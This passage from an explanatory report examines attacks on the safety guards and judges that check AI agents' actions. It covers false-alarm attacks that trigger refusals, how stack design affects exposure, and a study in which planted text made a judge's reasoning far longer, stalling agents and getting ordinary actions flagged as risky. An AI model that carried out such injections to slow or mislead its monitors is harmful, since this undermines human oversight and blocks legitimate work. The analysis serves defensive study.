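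Both scenarios require access to the victim's software or training data, and an attacker with that access could often do other damage. Zhang, Xiong and Mao argue that false alarms are harder to notice than software that stops working. A company could reduce the risk by keeping templates on its own server and checking them for changes, and by watching for a sudden rise in refusals to any one customer.

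These studies tested guards and models individually, but how a stack combines them should also affect how easily an attacker can cause false alarms. In a veto stack, where any component can block a request, each added component gives the attacker another target. In a cascade, the attacker has to cause two false alarms. An operator who wants protection from both jailbreaks and false-alarm attacks therefore can't just keep adding components that can block requests.

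#### Guards that take too long

A guard can also delay an agent without raising a false alarm. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a judge that writes out its reasoning before it allows each action. The researchers planted text in material that an agent would read. Across eight models, this text usually made the judge's reasoning between 13 and 63 times as long. Six earlier methods for slowing down language models lengthened a judge's reasoning by at most 20%.

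In tests on complete agent systems, the largest increases in delay ranged from 18 times for an agent that operates a desktop computer to 148 times for a group of cooperating agents. In the second case, one call to the judge took more than 12 minutes instead of about 5 seconds, but the average delay for the same type of attack was 8 times the normal one. Zhou and colleagues also estimate that a coding task's safety checks could take 59 minutes instead of 138 seconds. This estimate appears to be a projection, because it matches 15 checks of 9.2 seconds each multiplied by the average increase of 25.9 times.

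The delay can spread to agents that never read the planted text. When four agents took turns using one judge, a single affected agent reduced the group's throughput by 23.3% and made the others wait between 113 and 146 seconds. In the coding tests, the planted text also led the judge to rate some ordinary actions as risky, which could block legitimate work.

None of the defences tested by Zhou and colleagues solved the problem. Filters placed before the judge missed the planted text, and more capable judges sometimes reasoned for even longer. Limiting the judge's output does cap the delay. If a normal check takes 5 seconds and the software stops waiting after 20, an attacker can make a check take at most four times as long. But a check that is cut off gives no verdict, so the software must fail open or closed.

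A developer could give each agent its own share of the judge's capacity, so that a slow check delays only the agent that caused it. This requires more spare capacity, and that agent still has to wait. A first-stage judge that returns a single token, like the one in Claude Code, writes no reasoning for an attacker to prolong, but the attacker could still try to trigger the slower second stage.

If the software reports a timeout separately from a denial, as Codex does, an attacker who can see the message also learns that the delay worked.
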